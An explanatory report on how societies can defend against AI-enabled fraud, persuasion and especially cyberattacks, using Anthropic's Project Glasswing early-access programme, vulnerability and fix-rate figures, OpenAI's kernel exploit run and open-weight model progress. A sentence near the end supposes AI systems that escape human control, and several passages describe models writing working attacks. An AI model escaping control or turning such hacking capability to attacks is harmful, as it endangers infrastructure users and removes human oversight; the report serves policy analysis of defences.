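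Fraud that relies on a bank transfer can be stopped at the bank, however convincing the deception. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a model helped staff at a bank with early access to it stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, after a thief took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Rules can also give banks a reason to look harder for fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost.

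Political persuasion offers fewer points at which to intervene, because the harm is a false belief and there is no payment for a bank to stop. Bernardi and colleagues suggest having platforms check that account holders are human and having cameras and editing software record where an image came from. As a last resort, officials could rerun an election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done so, at least in some districts, for reasons unrelated to AI. A rerun corrects the count but may not change what voters believe, and a losing government could misuse the power to order one.

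For automated AI research, the remaining step to control is access to hardware, but hardware controls don't restrain the companies and governments that have the largest clusters. These are also the most likely to automate research first, so restraining them requires regulating what they do with their own models.

Cyberattacks require the fewest physical inputs. The attacker already has a computer and an internet connection, and needs no scarce ingredient that a supplier could withhold. The only remaining obstacle is the security of the target's software, so cyberattacks are the hardest test of the buffer idea.

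### Early access for defenders in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave about 50 organisations access to it through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. The company said no developer yet had safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The organisations searched their own software for flaws to repair before attackers had similar tools.

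By 22 May the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Ten days later, the first of the Commerce Department's June letters led Anthropic to switch off its newer model, Mythos 5, for all users, including defenders.

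On 6 October Anthropic reopened the scheme in three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Security teams, infrastructure operators and maintainers of open-source software can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work. Organisations that test systems by attacking them, with permission, can apply for the middle one. The highest has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the American government vet the group's members together. Anthropic also said partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners and does not show how many of the flaws were fixed.

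Repairs have been much slower, especially in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 such projects, and by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent.

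Anthropic expected that figure to rise because maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and some make repairs without announcing them. It also reported that several maintainers were overwhelmed and that some had asked it to slow down.

The fix rate did not rise. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by 9 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. About 1,650 findings were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

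Coverage such as Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compared the 217 repairs with the thousands of reports. The implied rate of 0.6 percent is probably too low, because the total seems to include many findings that nobody has checked or passed on. The repairs amount to at most 3 percent of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public. Even that is very low, and 15 recorded fixes in about two months is also low.

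Companies that repair their own code do far better than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. The difference comes mostly from staff and ownership. A company can tell its engineers to install a repair, while a volunteer has to read a stranger's report, decide whether it is right and find time to make the repair.

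OpenAI has also searched for flaws itself. In mid-October it ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model found 2,300 candidate bugs and wrote 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per attack. During the ten-day run, other contributors repaired just over 100 flaws of the same type. At that pace, repairing 948 would take about three months, even if nobody found any more.

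A repair also has to be installed on the affected machines. An Anthropic researcher reported a roughly ten-year-old Linux flaw that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October by changing four lines of code, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still listed as vulnerable. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and saw traffic that appeared to be scanning for them. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 used published repairs to build its attacks on Firefox.

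Open-weight models were catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. By July, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed one of them once. If open models trailed Mythos Preview by Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, they would match it in October or November 2026. They may take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Its developer, Anthropic, said in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

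The buffer was therefore long enough for a well-staffed software company and much too short for volunteer projects. So far the delay appears to have done little harm. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 Anthropic discoveries that VulnCheck found in the main public catalogue of software flaws. This is weak evidence, however, because few attackers had comparable models during those months and victims often discover attacks late.

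Glasswing also draws on both camps' approaches. It strengthens defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but defenders had a head start only because Anthropic kept the weights to itself. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Toner acknowledges that her limited delays are also a form of nonproliferation.

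### When the time is too short or goes unused

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the best tools. By June about 200 organisations had been offered access. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have no one to act on a list of flaws. Measures that work without finding the flaw may help them more. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid, which would help after any kind of attack or a storm.

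Preparation of this sort assumes that people can recover from a failure. An engineered pathogen that spreads as easily as flu could kill a great many people before a vaccine existed, and vaccines take months to make and distribute even when everything goes well. Toner says that adaptation might fail if several dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models that people already had much better at hacking. She is also less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. In such cases, upstream controls are much more valuable because of the delay they provide.

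A buffer is also useless if nobody acts during it. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government does badly. Restricting an AI company, by contrast, can take one signature. The events of 2026 fit this explanation. The Commerce Department forced two models offline within days of their release, while the revised DNA screening policy took eighteen months to appear.
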